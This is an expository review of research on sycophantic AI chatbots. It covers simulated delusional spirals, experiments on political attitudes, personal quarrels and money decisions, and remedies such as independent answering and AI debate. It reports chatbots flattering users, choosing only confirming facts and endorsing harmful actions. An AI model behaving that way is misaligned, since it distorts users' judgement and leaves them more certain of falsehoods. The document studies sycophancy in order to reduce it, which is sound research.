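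The evidence on discovery is weaker. The most direct test of whether agreement itself keeps people from the answer compared confirming with disconfirming examples, and discovery rates did not differ significantly (p = .143). A disconfirming example may show someone that her rule is wrong without showing her much about the right one, and she had only three rounds to find it. The big difference was between the default chatbot and random numbers, which were more varied as well as unbiased. Dropout rates also differed between conditions, so the groups that finished may not have been fully comparable.

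Batista and Griffiths report that the default and confirming chatbots led to statistically equivalent discovery rates. But they counted rates as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 percentage points, which is a wide margin when one of the rates is 5.9%. The interval for the difference, from −3.4 to 8.2 points, rules out a large difference but still allows one chatbot to be about twice as harmful as the other.

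The puzzle also favors the prediction, because the real rule was broader than most guesses. When the real rule is narrower than the guess, an example that fits the guess can refute it. Jhaveri and colleagues mention this as a long-standing objection to treating every confirming test as bias. In Wason's game, someone who guessed "any three numbers" could learn she was wrong by trying 6, 4, 2, which fits her guess but would get a "no".

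The default chatbot's behavior may not have been flattery. A model may treat a request for help with a hypothesis as a request to verify it, and models also favor confirming tests when working alone. Jhaveri and colleagues had eleven models from 2024 and 2025 play a version of Wason's game by themselves. All of them proposed more triples that fit their current guess than triples that contradicted it, and models that did this less tended to find more of the rules. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the rule in 73% of games, against 11% for GPT-4o. If the habit is this general, training that removes flattery might not remove it.

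### A hundred rounds with a flatterer

Three rounds are too few to show how far a belief might go. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated 100-round conversations to study cases where chatbot users became dangerously sure of outlandish ideas. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* reports that the paper cites nearly 300 documented cases and at least 14 deaths.

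The simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are. She starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. She says "safe" or "dangerous", with probabilities that match her current belief.
2. The world produces two news items. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one item. With probability π it is sycophantic and gives whichever report, true or invented, would do most to support what she just said. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately.
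4. She updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so twelve more reports for "dangerous" than against it take her from 50% to over 99%. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point. They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π.

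With an impartial chatbot, a simulated user can become sure of a falsehood only through an unlikely run of misleading evidence, which happened in fewer than 0.8% of conversations. This outcome was already significantly more common when the chatbot was sycophantic in one round out of ten, and it occurred in half of conversations when the chatbot was sycophantic in every round (π = 1). When the chatbot was sycophantic in 80% of rounds (π = 0.8), most users quickly became sure of either the truth or the falsehood, depending on which way they leaned early on, rather than ending up mildly misinformed.

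Invented news would mislead people even without flattery, so the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made random claims unrelated to what the user had said. It also caused spirals, but significantly fewer at every value of π above zero. The difference comes from the feedback, since believing one random falsehood doesn't make the next one more likely.

This fully sycophantic chatbot always gives the most supportive report, whereas the assistant in the restaurant example sent a contrary review one time in five. If the restaurant assistant also always sent the most supportive review, everyone who said "good" would move to 0.86 and everyone who said "poor" to 0.27, and the overall average would rise from 0.60 to 0.62. The average stays the same only when the assistant samples from the user's hypothesis. Always picking the best evidence for each user's view shifts the average toward whichever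 view was initially more popular.

### True facts and suspicious users

Chandra and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the chatbot could report only true items but could still choose the more agreeable of the two. This reduced the number of spirals, but they remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even at π = 0.1.

True reports can mislead in this model. Only 40% of news items suggest that vaccines are dangerous, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the chatbot's two items does (1 − 0.6²). A user who says "dangerous" to a fully sycophantic chatbot will see a true item in her favor 64% of the time, and she will assume these items were chosen at random. If she says "safe", she sees support for that 84% of the time. While she is undecided, the two effects cancel out and she tends to drift toward the truth, as she would with an impartial chatbot. But once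 her belief in "safe" falls below about 29%, she says "dangerous" so often that the selected items tend to push it lower. Seeing three more items that suggest danger than safety at the start is enough to take her past that point.

The examples in the rule-discovery experiment were of this kind. They all fitted the real rule, so the chatbot misled people only by what it left out.

The other remedy was to warn the user. The informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot works but not how often this one is sycophantic, so she starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and revises her estimate during the conversation. Spirals happened in roughly 1% of her conversations, compared with up to half of the naive user's. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5 they became rarer, because the flattery was so frequent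 that she noticed it and stopped learning much from the chatbot.

The informed user was more vulnerable to a flattering chatbot that told only the truth than to one that made things up. With the truthful chatbot, spirals were significantly more common than the baseline whenever π was 0.2 or more, including at the high values where the user can detect flattery that relies on invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selection among true facts is harder to detect statistically than invention.

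The paper's title says that this happens "even in ideal Bayesians". That is true, but nearly all of the dramatic results come from the naive user, who calculates perfectly from the false premise that the chatbot is impartial. If a user starts undecided and has a correct model of the chatbot, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood to 1 in 99, averaged over the values of π she considers possible. The informed user's results are close to that limit, so she is wrong about as often as someone who claims 99% certainty should expect to be. Chandra and colleagues reply, in effect, that small increases matter at scale, and quote OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

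### From the model to real conversations

Real people often discount what an AI tells them, as the radiologists did when they gave its evidence a quarter of its proper weight. Someone too stubborn to update could hear a hundred rounds of flattery without changing their mind. The Decoder describes the simulated user as an upper bound on human robustness because real people should do worse than an ideal reasoner, but that doesn't follow if they update too little. Its other caveat is sounder. A model with one yes-or-no question can make a mechanism plausible but can't show how often it operates.

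The simulated user also has no source of information except the chatbot. Suppose she reads some news. Each independent item has a 60% chance of moving her one step toward the truth and a 40% chance of moving her one step away, for an average gain of a fifth of a step. A fully sycophantic chatbot that can invent its reports moves her a whole step the wrong way each time she says "dangerous". She would need to read more than five independent items per round to outweigh this on average, although a single much stronger piece of evidence, such as a large trial, could move her as far as many headlines. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models a user whose opinion can settle in either of two stable states, one of them delusional. The outcome depends on the quality of the user's outside sources, as well as on the chatbot's sycophancy and the user's taste for flattery.

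Flattery in real conversations is also more complicated than a choice between two headlines. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed chat logs from people who had been through delusional spirals. The chatbot summarized what the user had said in 36.3% of its messages and attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5%, for instance by telling one that an idea could become "multibillion-dollar IP". It often did both at once, restating a thought, extending it and calling it important. Chatbots sometimes also dismissed counter-evidence when users brought it up. A restatement contains no new example for a Bayesian to update on, so if it makes people surer, it does so through a mechanism that neither model includes. The logs are not enough to determine whether it does, because they come only from people whose conversations went wrong.

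## What agreeable assistants do to beliefs and choices

The models of delusional spirals show how an agreeable chatbot could make someone sure of a falsehood, but their users are simulated. In 2025 and 2026, three research teams had thousands of real people talk with agreeable chatbots about politics, their own quarrels, and decisions that often involved real money. Two teams reported harm to people's judgment. The third found that even when an assistant's arguments favored users' views, it moved their choices away from those views.

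### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot was told to validate their opinion on gun control, and another group's was told to question it and open them to other perspectives. A third group used GPT-4o without added instructions, and a control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. Before and after the discussion, everyone rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people and GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

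Conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and people more certain of them. The disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect, according to the paper's abstract. (A Particle.news summary, *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, reports that they did not reduce extremity, but the abstract is the better source.) Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), who ran the experiment on choices, report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that unmodified versions of the same models had no effect on attitudes, so the harm came from the chatbots that the researchers had instructed to validate people.

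In the third experiment, with 1,183 people and versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, some chatbots gave people facts, while others only validated or disagreed with them. One-sided facts mainly caused the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. In the simulations of delusional spirals, too, a chatbot could mislead its user just by choosing which true reports to share.

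Talking with a validating chatbot also made people more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Facts about gun control have no bearing on how empathetic someone is, so validation probably contributed more to this effect than evidence did.

People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone who thinks a source is impartial has no reason to discount it. But people can recognize sycophancy when a researcher asks them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, a 2026 paper that developed a questionnaire for this purpose, people rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than chatbots designed not to be. The difference was much smaller for excitement (0.46) than for uncritical agreement (2.17), so people were noticing more than an enthusiastic tone.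 These results are compatible because a person can see that a chatbot agrees with her about everything and still think it is fair, since she thinks she is right.

### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful actions such as forging a signature. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts, although the forum had judged all the writers to be in the wrong. They endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

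The paper's best-known figure is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. People approved in 39% of cases, and the 49% is probably a difference in percentage points, which would put the models at nearly 90%. If it were a ratio, they would be at about 58%. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from 39%, and Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean commentary, cites a press report that puts the highest model at 94%, or 55 points above people. These rates count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave 885 such answers to the 3,027 requests for advice, so its approval rate across all answers was well below 90%.

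Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves as the writer in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, all of which readers had judged to be the writer's fault. They then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with an approving or disapproving chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how approval, compared with disapproval, changed people's answers on seven-point scales.

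| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologizing, taking the initiative to improve things, or changing one's own behavior. The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own conflicts, which they knew much more about than the chatbot did. The 95% intervals run from 0.81 to 1.26 for feeling in the right and from −0.75 to −0.22 for repair. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

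Neither a warmer tone nor the label significantly affected these judgments. People trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Approval had a larger effect on people who saw its source as objective. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so here too the agreeable version was more one-sided as well as friendlier.

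All of these effects come from comparing approval with disapproval. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the comparison chatbot in the first type of experiment had instructions to be critical but polite. In the live chats, people rated how right they had been at about 5.2 on average after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. Without knowing what rating they would have given without any AI, we can't tell how much of that difference came from approval and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. They had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

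We also don't know who was at fault in the conflicts people recalled, so some who became less willing to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. The experiments provide strong evidence that a chatbot's verdict affects how people judge their own conduct, but they don't show that people who consult an ordinary assistant end up worse than people who consult nobody.

Studies of single conversations could also miss effects that build up over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) studied people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI. Participants said they wanted different kinds of support from AI and from close friends and family, but the AI reliably gave them what they associated with close relationships, such as feeling understood. As the title indicates, talking with other people came to seem harder and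 less rewarding. If someone confides less in her friends as a result, she hears less from the people most likely to tell her she has misjudged a quarrel.

### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether AI advice pushes people further in the direction they already lean. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. These included estimating a tax bill, splitting money between savings and a stock fund, and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. In most tasks, money depended on the choice.

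In one task, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount would double on the way, with a 10% chance of being lost. Participants first said whether they were leaning toward sending a lot or little. They then did one of three things, which the researchers assigned at random for each task:

1. They made their decision without any chat.
2. They talked to an assistant whose instructions imitated ordinary products such as ChatGPT.
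3. They talked to the same assistant with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

Participants talked with either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes. They could edit the prewritten opening message, which described the decision and stated their leaning.

The default assistant was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and in the average conversation 62% of its arguments supported that leaning. In all 30 tasks, it agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticized. The extra instruction raised the share of supporting arguments to 77%.

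Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarization as the difference between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. They expressed this difference in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat.

| | No chat | Default assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments supporting the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

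The default assistant narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with both groups moving toward the middle by similar amounts. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks and widened with even marginal significance in only one, a hypothetical coffee purchase. The more sycophantic assistant removed most of the narrowing, so people were not immune to sycophancy, but it did not drive the groups apart. The gap with this assistant was not significantly different from the gap with no chat.

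The 0.22 figure may be somewhat too high. Three tasks offered only two options, and someone leaning toward one can only switch to the other, so even random confusion would bring the groups' choices together. When the researchers replaced those choices with people's confidence in each option, the narrowing fell to 0.13. Confusion can't be the whole explanation, though, because the default assistant also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer.

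It also raised their confidence, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others. Conlon and Schwardmann treat this as a sign that people also made better decisions in tasks without a correct answer. That inference is weak, because mirrored reviews made restaurant-goers more confident without giving them any information. Another reason for caution is that the study's more sycophantic assistant raised confidence more than the default one but reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis.

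Smaller differences between people are not always an improvement either, because an assistant that pulled everyone toward its own answer would also shrink them. When a question has a correct answer, the gain in accuracy suggests that the pull helped on average. Nobody can check whether it helped on a question such as how much to give a stranger.

To see whether their assistant was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's default assistant, and all were less sycophantic than the experiment's more sycophantic assistant. The researchers found no significant trend since 2024. The comparison covers only first replies about decisions like these. It did not include stored user profiles, which made several models much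 more agreeable in earlier tests.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and few predicted the results. Most (85%) correctly predicted that the assistant would be sycophantic, but 82% expected it to push people's choices further apart. Only six predicted both that it would bring choices together and that sycophancy would work against this. Most of those who expected choices to come together thought a sycophantic assistant would have more of this effect than a neutral one, but in the experiment the more sycophantic assistant narrowed the gap less than the default one.

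### Why the results differ

The three teams gave people different chatbots, compared them with different alternatives, and measured different things.

| Experiments | Agreeable chatbot | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Instructed to validate; also unmodified | Chat about pets; chatbot instructed to disagree | Stated attitudes and certainty |
| Cheng and colleagues | Instructed to approve | Chatbot instructed to disapprove | Feeling in the right, willingness to repair |
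| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default; also instructed to build confidence | No chat | Choices, mostly with money at stake |

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from their different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots that took opposite sides, which provides little evidence about how either compares with no chatbot at all. The other two teams included people who had no relevant conversation, and neither found that a default chatbot made views or choices more extreme. It had no effect in the political experiments, and it made people's choices more similar in the decision tasks. The least reassuring evidence about default chatbots comes from the rule-discovery experiment, where people became slightly more confident in guesses that were mostly wrong.

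The difference between default and instructed sycophancy doesn't fully explain the results. In the live chats about personal conflicts, the instructed chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so the researchers hadn't exaggerated its approval. Two teams also instructed chatbots to be more agreeable than usual and got different results. The chatbots in the political experiments made people more extreme than the control group, but the more sycophantic assistant in the decision tasks didn't, even though it was more sycophantic than any of the 54 models.

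Part of the reason may be that one team measured attitudes and the other choices. Participants lost nothing by moving further along a scale about gun control, but they could lose money by giving away too much or misjudging a tax bill. The topics also differed. People's views on abortion or on a quarrel with a friend are often part of how they see themselves, while few people identify with a view about how to split a budget between two goods. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or ego is involved. They found no significant difference between their moral tasks and the others, but the moral tasks were mostly games with small sums. None of the three teams asked the same question with and without money at stake, so the effects of stakes and topic can't be separated.

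Another possible explanation is that the assistant told people things they didn't know. This is an inference, since none of the experiments varied how much people already knew. Suppose someone leaning toward sending money to the stranger has thought of four arguments for it and none against. The default assistant gives her eight arguments, five for and three against, which is close to its actual balance. She had already thought of four of the five, so she hears one new argument for sending the money and three against. An assistant can therefore favor her view and still move her away from it. With the more sycophantic assistant, the split is about six to two, so she hears two new arguments on each side and has no reason to change her mind.

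These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the results. They may also explain why default chatbots had no effect on political attitudes. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about gun control from both sides, so a default chatbot would have had little new to tell them. A chatbot told to validate users could still make them more extreme by supplying new facts on only one side. As with the doctor and her AI, the effect depends less on how many of the assistant's arguments agree with the user than on which of those arguments the user already knows.

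Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In the decision tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on polarization better than agreement or flattery did, much as one-sided facts mattered more than validation in the political experiments. The default assistant narrowed the gap by 0.36 standard deviations among people who had answered a comprehension question about the task incorrectly, and by 0.19 among the rest. This pattern is consistent with the assistant helping those with more to learn, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

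A proper test of how familiarity affects the results would give people the same sycophantic assistant on a familiar and an unfamiliar topic, or teach some of them the main arguments beforehand. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on how biased information and sycophancy affect attitudes to ranked-choice voting, which the paper calls a lesser-known policy. Ranked-choice voting is a better topic than gun control for studying new information, but an experiment on one policy can't show how much familiarity matters.

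### Do people want to be agreed with?

Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them. In the experiments on personal conflicts, participants rated approving replies 9–15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, trusted their source more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

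In the decision tasks, however, people slightly preferred the less sycophantic assistant. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, a marginally significant difference. These effects are tiny. The choice of model mattered more, with GPT-5.2 scoring 0.18 points higher on usefulness than GPT-4o.

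The newest evidence suggests how both results can be right. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, the default version had no added instructions about its manner, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. They tested each version on factual questions, repeatedly pushing back in favor of a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each talked with one version about content moderation on social media, a four-day week, and a ban on single-use plastics.

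| Version | Factual answers correct after pushback | Discussions after which opinions were further from neutral | Discussions after which confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 19% | 14% |
| Default | 60% | 28% | 4% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 28% | 7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 26% | 10% |

People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and as less trustworthy than the default. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 on a five-point scale, against 4.41 for the default. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default on any of these ratings.

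Rathje's and Cheng's teams found that people strongly preferred an assistant that agreed with them to one that challenged them. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for an assistant more agreeable than the default, and they suggest that current models may already be about as validating as users want. That would be unsurprising if developers train assistants on ratings that reward agreement. It would also mean that user ratings might not push models to become more sycophantic, but that a company would get lower ratings if it made its assistant less so.

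This reconciliation is limited because only about 50 people used each version, and Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest preference for more sycophancy. Their instructions also changed the assistant's tone along with how much it agreed, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement. If so, a more tactful assistant could be both accurate and popular.

The same study weakens the case that sycophancy changes opinions. People changed their rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, whichever version they used. The study had no group without a chatbot, so discussing a topic may have been enough to make people more confident. The objective version seemed more likely than the default to leave people less sure, but the overall difference between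 versions was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). In a second study, 198 people revised emails using feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

What people use assistants for also matters. When Conlon and Schwardmann let participants say which tasks they wanted help with, participants asked for it more often in tasks that were complex or had a correct answer, and less often in moral ones. The narrowing effect was also larger among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less. These results are reassuring about decisions like the ones in the experiment. But Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI, which suggests that many people do consult it on questions with no correct answer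 to check its advice against.

### What conversation logs can and can't show

Experiments with a few thousand people measure average effects and are poor at detecting rare ones. If an assistant seriously distorted the judgment of one user in 10,000, the political experiments, with 3,285 participants, would probably include no such person. At the same rate, it would affect 90,000 of the 900 million weekly ChatGPT users that Conlon and Schwardmann cite for February 2026. An assistant could therefore improve the average decision and still seriously harm many people.

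Particle.news summarizes research that looks for such cases in real conversations. The summary describes risks that are low in any one chat but add up to substantial harm, and its headline refers to rising cases of "disempowerment", which roughly means that users lose hold of their own judgment. These counts depend on what the researchers treat as harmful and which conversations they can see. A count may rise because chatbots are getting worse or because more people are bringing them personal problems.

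The logs of people who went through delusional spirals have the opposite limitation. They come only from conversations that went wrong, so they can't show how common such cases are or how many people received as much praise and came to no harm.

Neither kind of analysis can establish that agreement caused the harm. Suppose a man tells a chatbot every night that his colleagues are plotting against him, the chatbot agrees, and he becomes more certain each week. The chatbot may have made him worse. He may also have been getting worse already and talked to it more as a result, and a chatbot that mirrors its users would sound more extreme because he did. The log would look the same in both cases, so a researcher would need to know what similar users believed after talking to a less agreeable chatbot, or to none.

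## Ways to keep the person's and the AI's contributions independent

The simplest way to keep the AI from mirroring the doctor's opinion is for her to leave it out of the question. The two may still rely on overlapping evidence, such as the same X-ray. She may also adopt the AI's mistakes if she reads its answer first. To keep both opinions independent, she has to write down her answer before she sees the AI's, and the AI has to produce its answer without seeing hers.

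### Answering separately

The trial by Everett and colleagues tested each of these precautions on its own. In one arm, the physicians saw the AI's answer before giving theirs, and in the other, the AI was given the physicians' answers before producing its own.

Overall scores did not differ significantly between the arms, but physicians scored about 9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first (interval 1 to 16). The AI may have been more useful when it had not seen the physicians' answers, or physicians may have found it easier to adopt a good answer before committing to one of their own. The trial can't separate these explanations because it had no arm in which the physician and the AI answered independently and then compared answers.

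Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure with both precautions. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure using answers from people who had worked without AI, taken from 10 existing data sets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. They compared it with people who received the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves. The tiebreaker procedure was more accurate in all 10 data sets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

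The gain came from disputed cases. When the AI was right, people who had already answered switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while tiebreakers sided with it 71% of the time. The table applies the average rates to 1,000 cases.

| Disputed cases | Number | Correct with AI as adviser | Correct with tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 210 | 71 | 149 |
| AI wrong | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 |

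(These are rough figures, so the gain of 35 cases does not exactly match the reported 4.45 points.)

When the AI was wrong, tiebreakers did worse than people who stuck to their first answer. They rejected the AI's mistake only 47% of the time, probably because a case that misleads the AI often misleads people too. If a confusing X-ray leads the first doctor and the AI to the same wrong answer, no one reviews the case again.

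The main drawback is that the procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set. This extra help also makes the comparison somewhat unfair, since some of the gain may come from the additional human opinion rather than from independence. A fairer test would also give people with AI advice a colleague to consult in disputed cases. The tiebreaker must be competent too, because with a poor performer in that role, the procedure did 1 to 3 points worse than ordinary AI advice.

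Committing first also makes the doctor think before she can rely on the AI. Designers call steps with this purpose cognitive forcing functions. Other examples are a "diagnostic time-out" and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such steps reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but that people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. Doctors may therefore look for ways around them.

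Later experiments have applied the idea to writing, where a user can accept a whole batch of suggestions with one click. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), some students had to accept or reject eight AI suggestions one at a time and write a reason for each decision, while others decided without giving reasons. Requiring written reasons may prevent careless acceptance, but students write them after reading the suggestion, so the reasons can't show what the students would have written without it.

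### Separating the AI's reading from the user's opinion

Users often reveal what they think, so developers also try to make the AI's answer depend less on it. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic reduced sycophancy only moderately across six models and could backfire. Having the models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite cut sycophancy to nearly zero, and they still responded to real evidence. This method resembles the doctor's test of submitting the same X-ray with a different stated opinion, except that the model makes the comparison itself before answering.

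Developers can also change how models are trained. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reported that adding machine-generated training examples led models to repeat users' opinions less often. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) split the training reward into five parts, including one for resisting pressure and one for staying faithful to the evidence supplied. Sycophancy fell by up to 17 points on a test that used a kind of pressure absent from the training.

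They had good reason to reward the two separately, because a model that ignored everything a user said would be useless. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's statement may contain valid evidence, so changing an answer in response may be rational. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributes the fault to models giving too much weight to bare assertions. "I think it's pneumonia" should move the AI less than "she has had a fever and a wet cough for four days".

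But even an AI that gives the doctor's opinion exactly the right weight can mislead her. Suppose pneumonia starts out 50% likely, and the doctor and the AI each have independent evidence that alone would make it 80% likely. Together, their evidence makes it 94% likely. If the AI knows her opinion, it can correctly report 94%. If she then treats that as independent of her own opinion and combines the two, she counts her evidence twice and reaches 98.5%.

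She could avoid this if the AI reported its own reading of 80% and then, separately, the combined figure. Similarly, the system in the trial by Everett and colleagues produced a table marking each diagnosis as the physician's, the AI's or both, with a short critique. However, it left out this joint analysis in 10% of the cases where physicians had answered first.

A diagnosis marked "both" may still rest on one white patch that the doctor and the AI each noticed. To deal with this overlap, the AI has to show the doctor which of its evidence is new to her, as the adapted SHAP explanations do. This requires either records of what doctors decide without the AI or a doctor willing to list what she has already noticed.

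### Choosing and training an AI for what people miss

A hospital can also reduce the overlap between the AI and its doctors by choosing a different AI. Guo and colleagues compared several models for reading chest X-rays and found that, among models of similar accuracy, some added more to doctors' decisions than others, however the different types of error were weighted. If a hospital has its doctors' unaided decisions on the cases the models read, it could pick the model that adds the most.

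Developers can train an AI specifically to make its contributions independent of the person's. Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 project by Wilder and colleagues on detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Wilder's team modeled where pathologists tended to fail and trained an AI to be most effective there. The AI also learned when to defer to a pathologist.

An invented example shows how much this can change the choice of system. Of 100 cancers, a pathologist finds 80 on her own.

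| | Cancers found by AI alone | Of the 20 she misses, found by AI | Most the pair could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | 85 | 10 | 90 |
| AI trained on her misses | 50 | 18 | 98 |

The general AI would score much higher on a benchmark, but the specialized one is the better partner, as long as its false alarms are no worse and she acts on its correct warnings.

The drawback is that the specialized AI is built around particular people. If the hospital hires pathologists with other weaknesses, or the present ones start leaving difficult slides to the AI, its training no longer matches what they miss. It would also be a poor replacement when no pathologist was available. Updates that make an AI more accurate in general can also make its team perform worse. Amin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which this could happen because people came to rely on the AI too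 much.

### Why disagreement is no remedy

An assistant that always disagrees with a doctor is no more independent of her than one that always agrees. Suppose it answers "healthy" whenever she says "pneumonia" and "pneumonia" whenever she says "healthy". Its answer depends entirely on hers, so it adds 0 bits of information about the patient. If she mistakes the assistant for an independent colleague, she will lose confidence in her correct diagnoses as well as her wrong ones.

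In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half of them skeptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for a randomly assigned side, which could match or oppose the person's first answer. In others, two AIs argued opposite sides over three rounds. All the advisers ran on GPT-4o and could cite reference sources.

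| What the AI argued for | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own answer | 60.0% | 61.3% |
| The opposite answer | 62.8% | 58.7% |
| Both answers, in a debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |

When faced with opposition, 75% of people who started out wrong switched to the right answer, but only 49% of those who started out right kept theirs. At those rates, an assistant that always opposed its users would improve their accuracy only if fewer than about 60% of their first answers were right, and it would most harm the users who were most accurate to begin with.

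Batista and Griffiths's rule-discovery experiment supports the same conclusion. When people saw examples chosen to contradict their guesses, 14.1% of them found the rule, less than half the rate among people who saw examples chosen without regard to their guesses. Disagreeable chatbots made political opinions less extreme and less certain, but this helps only people whose opinions were too extreme or too certain to begin with.

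A debate avoids the problem because the AIs' positions do not depend on the user's. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, without telling the debaters what people believed. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

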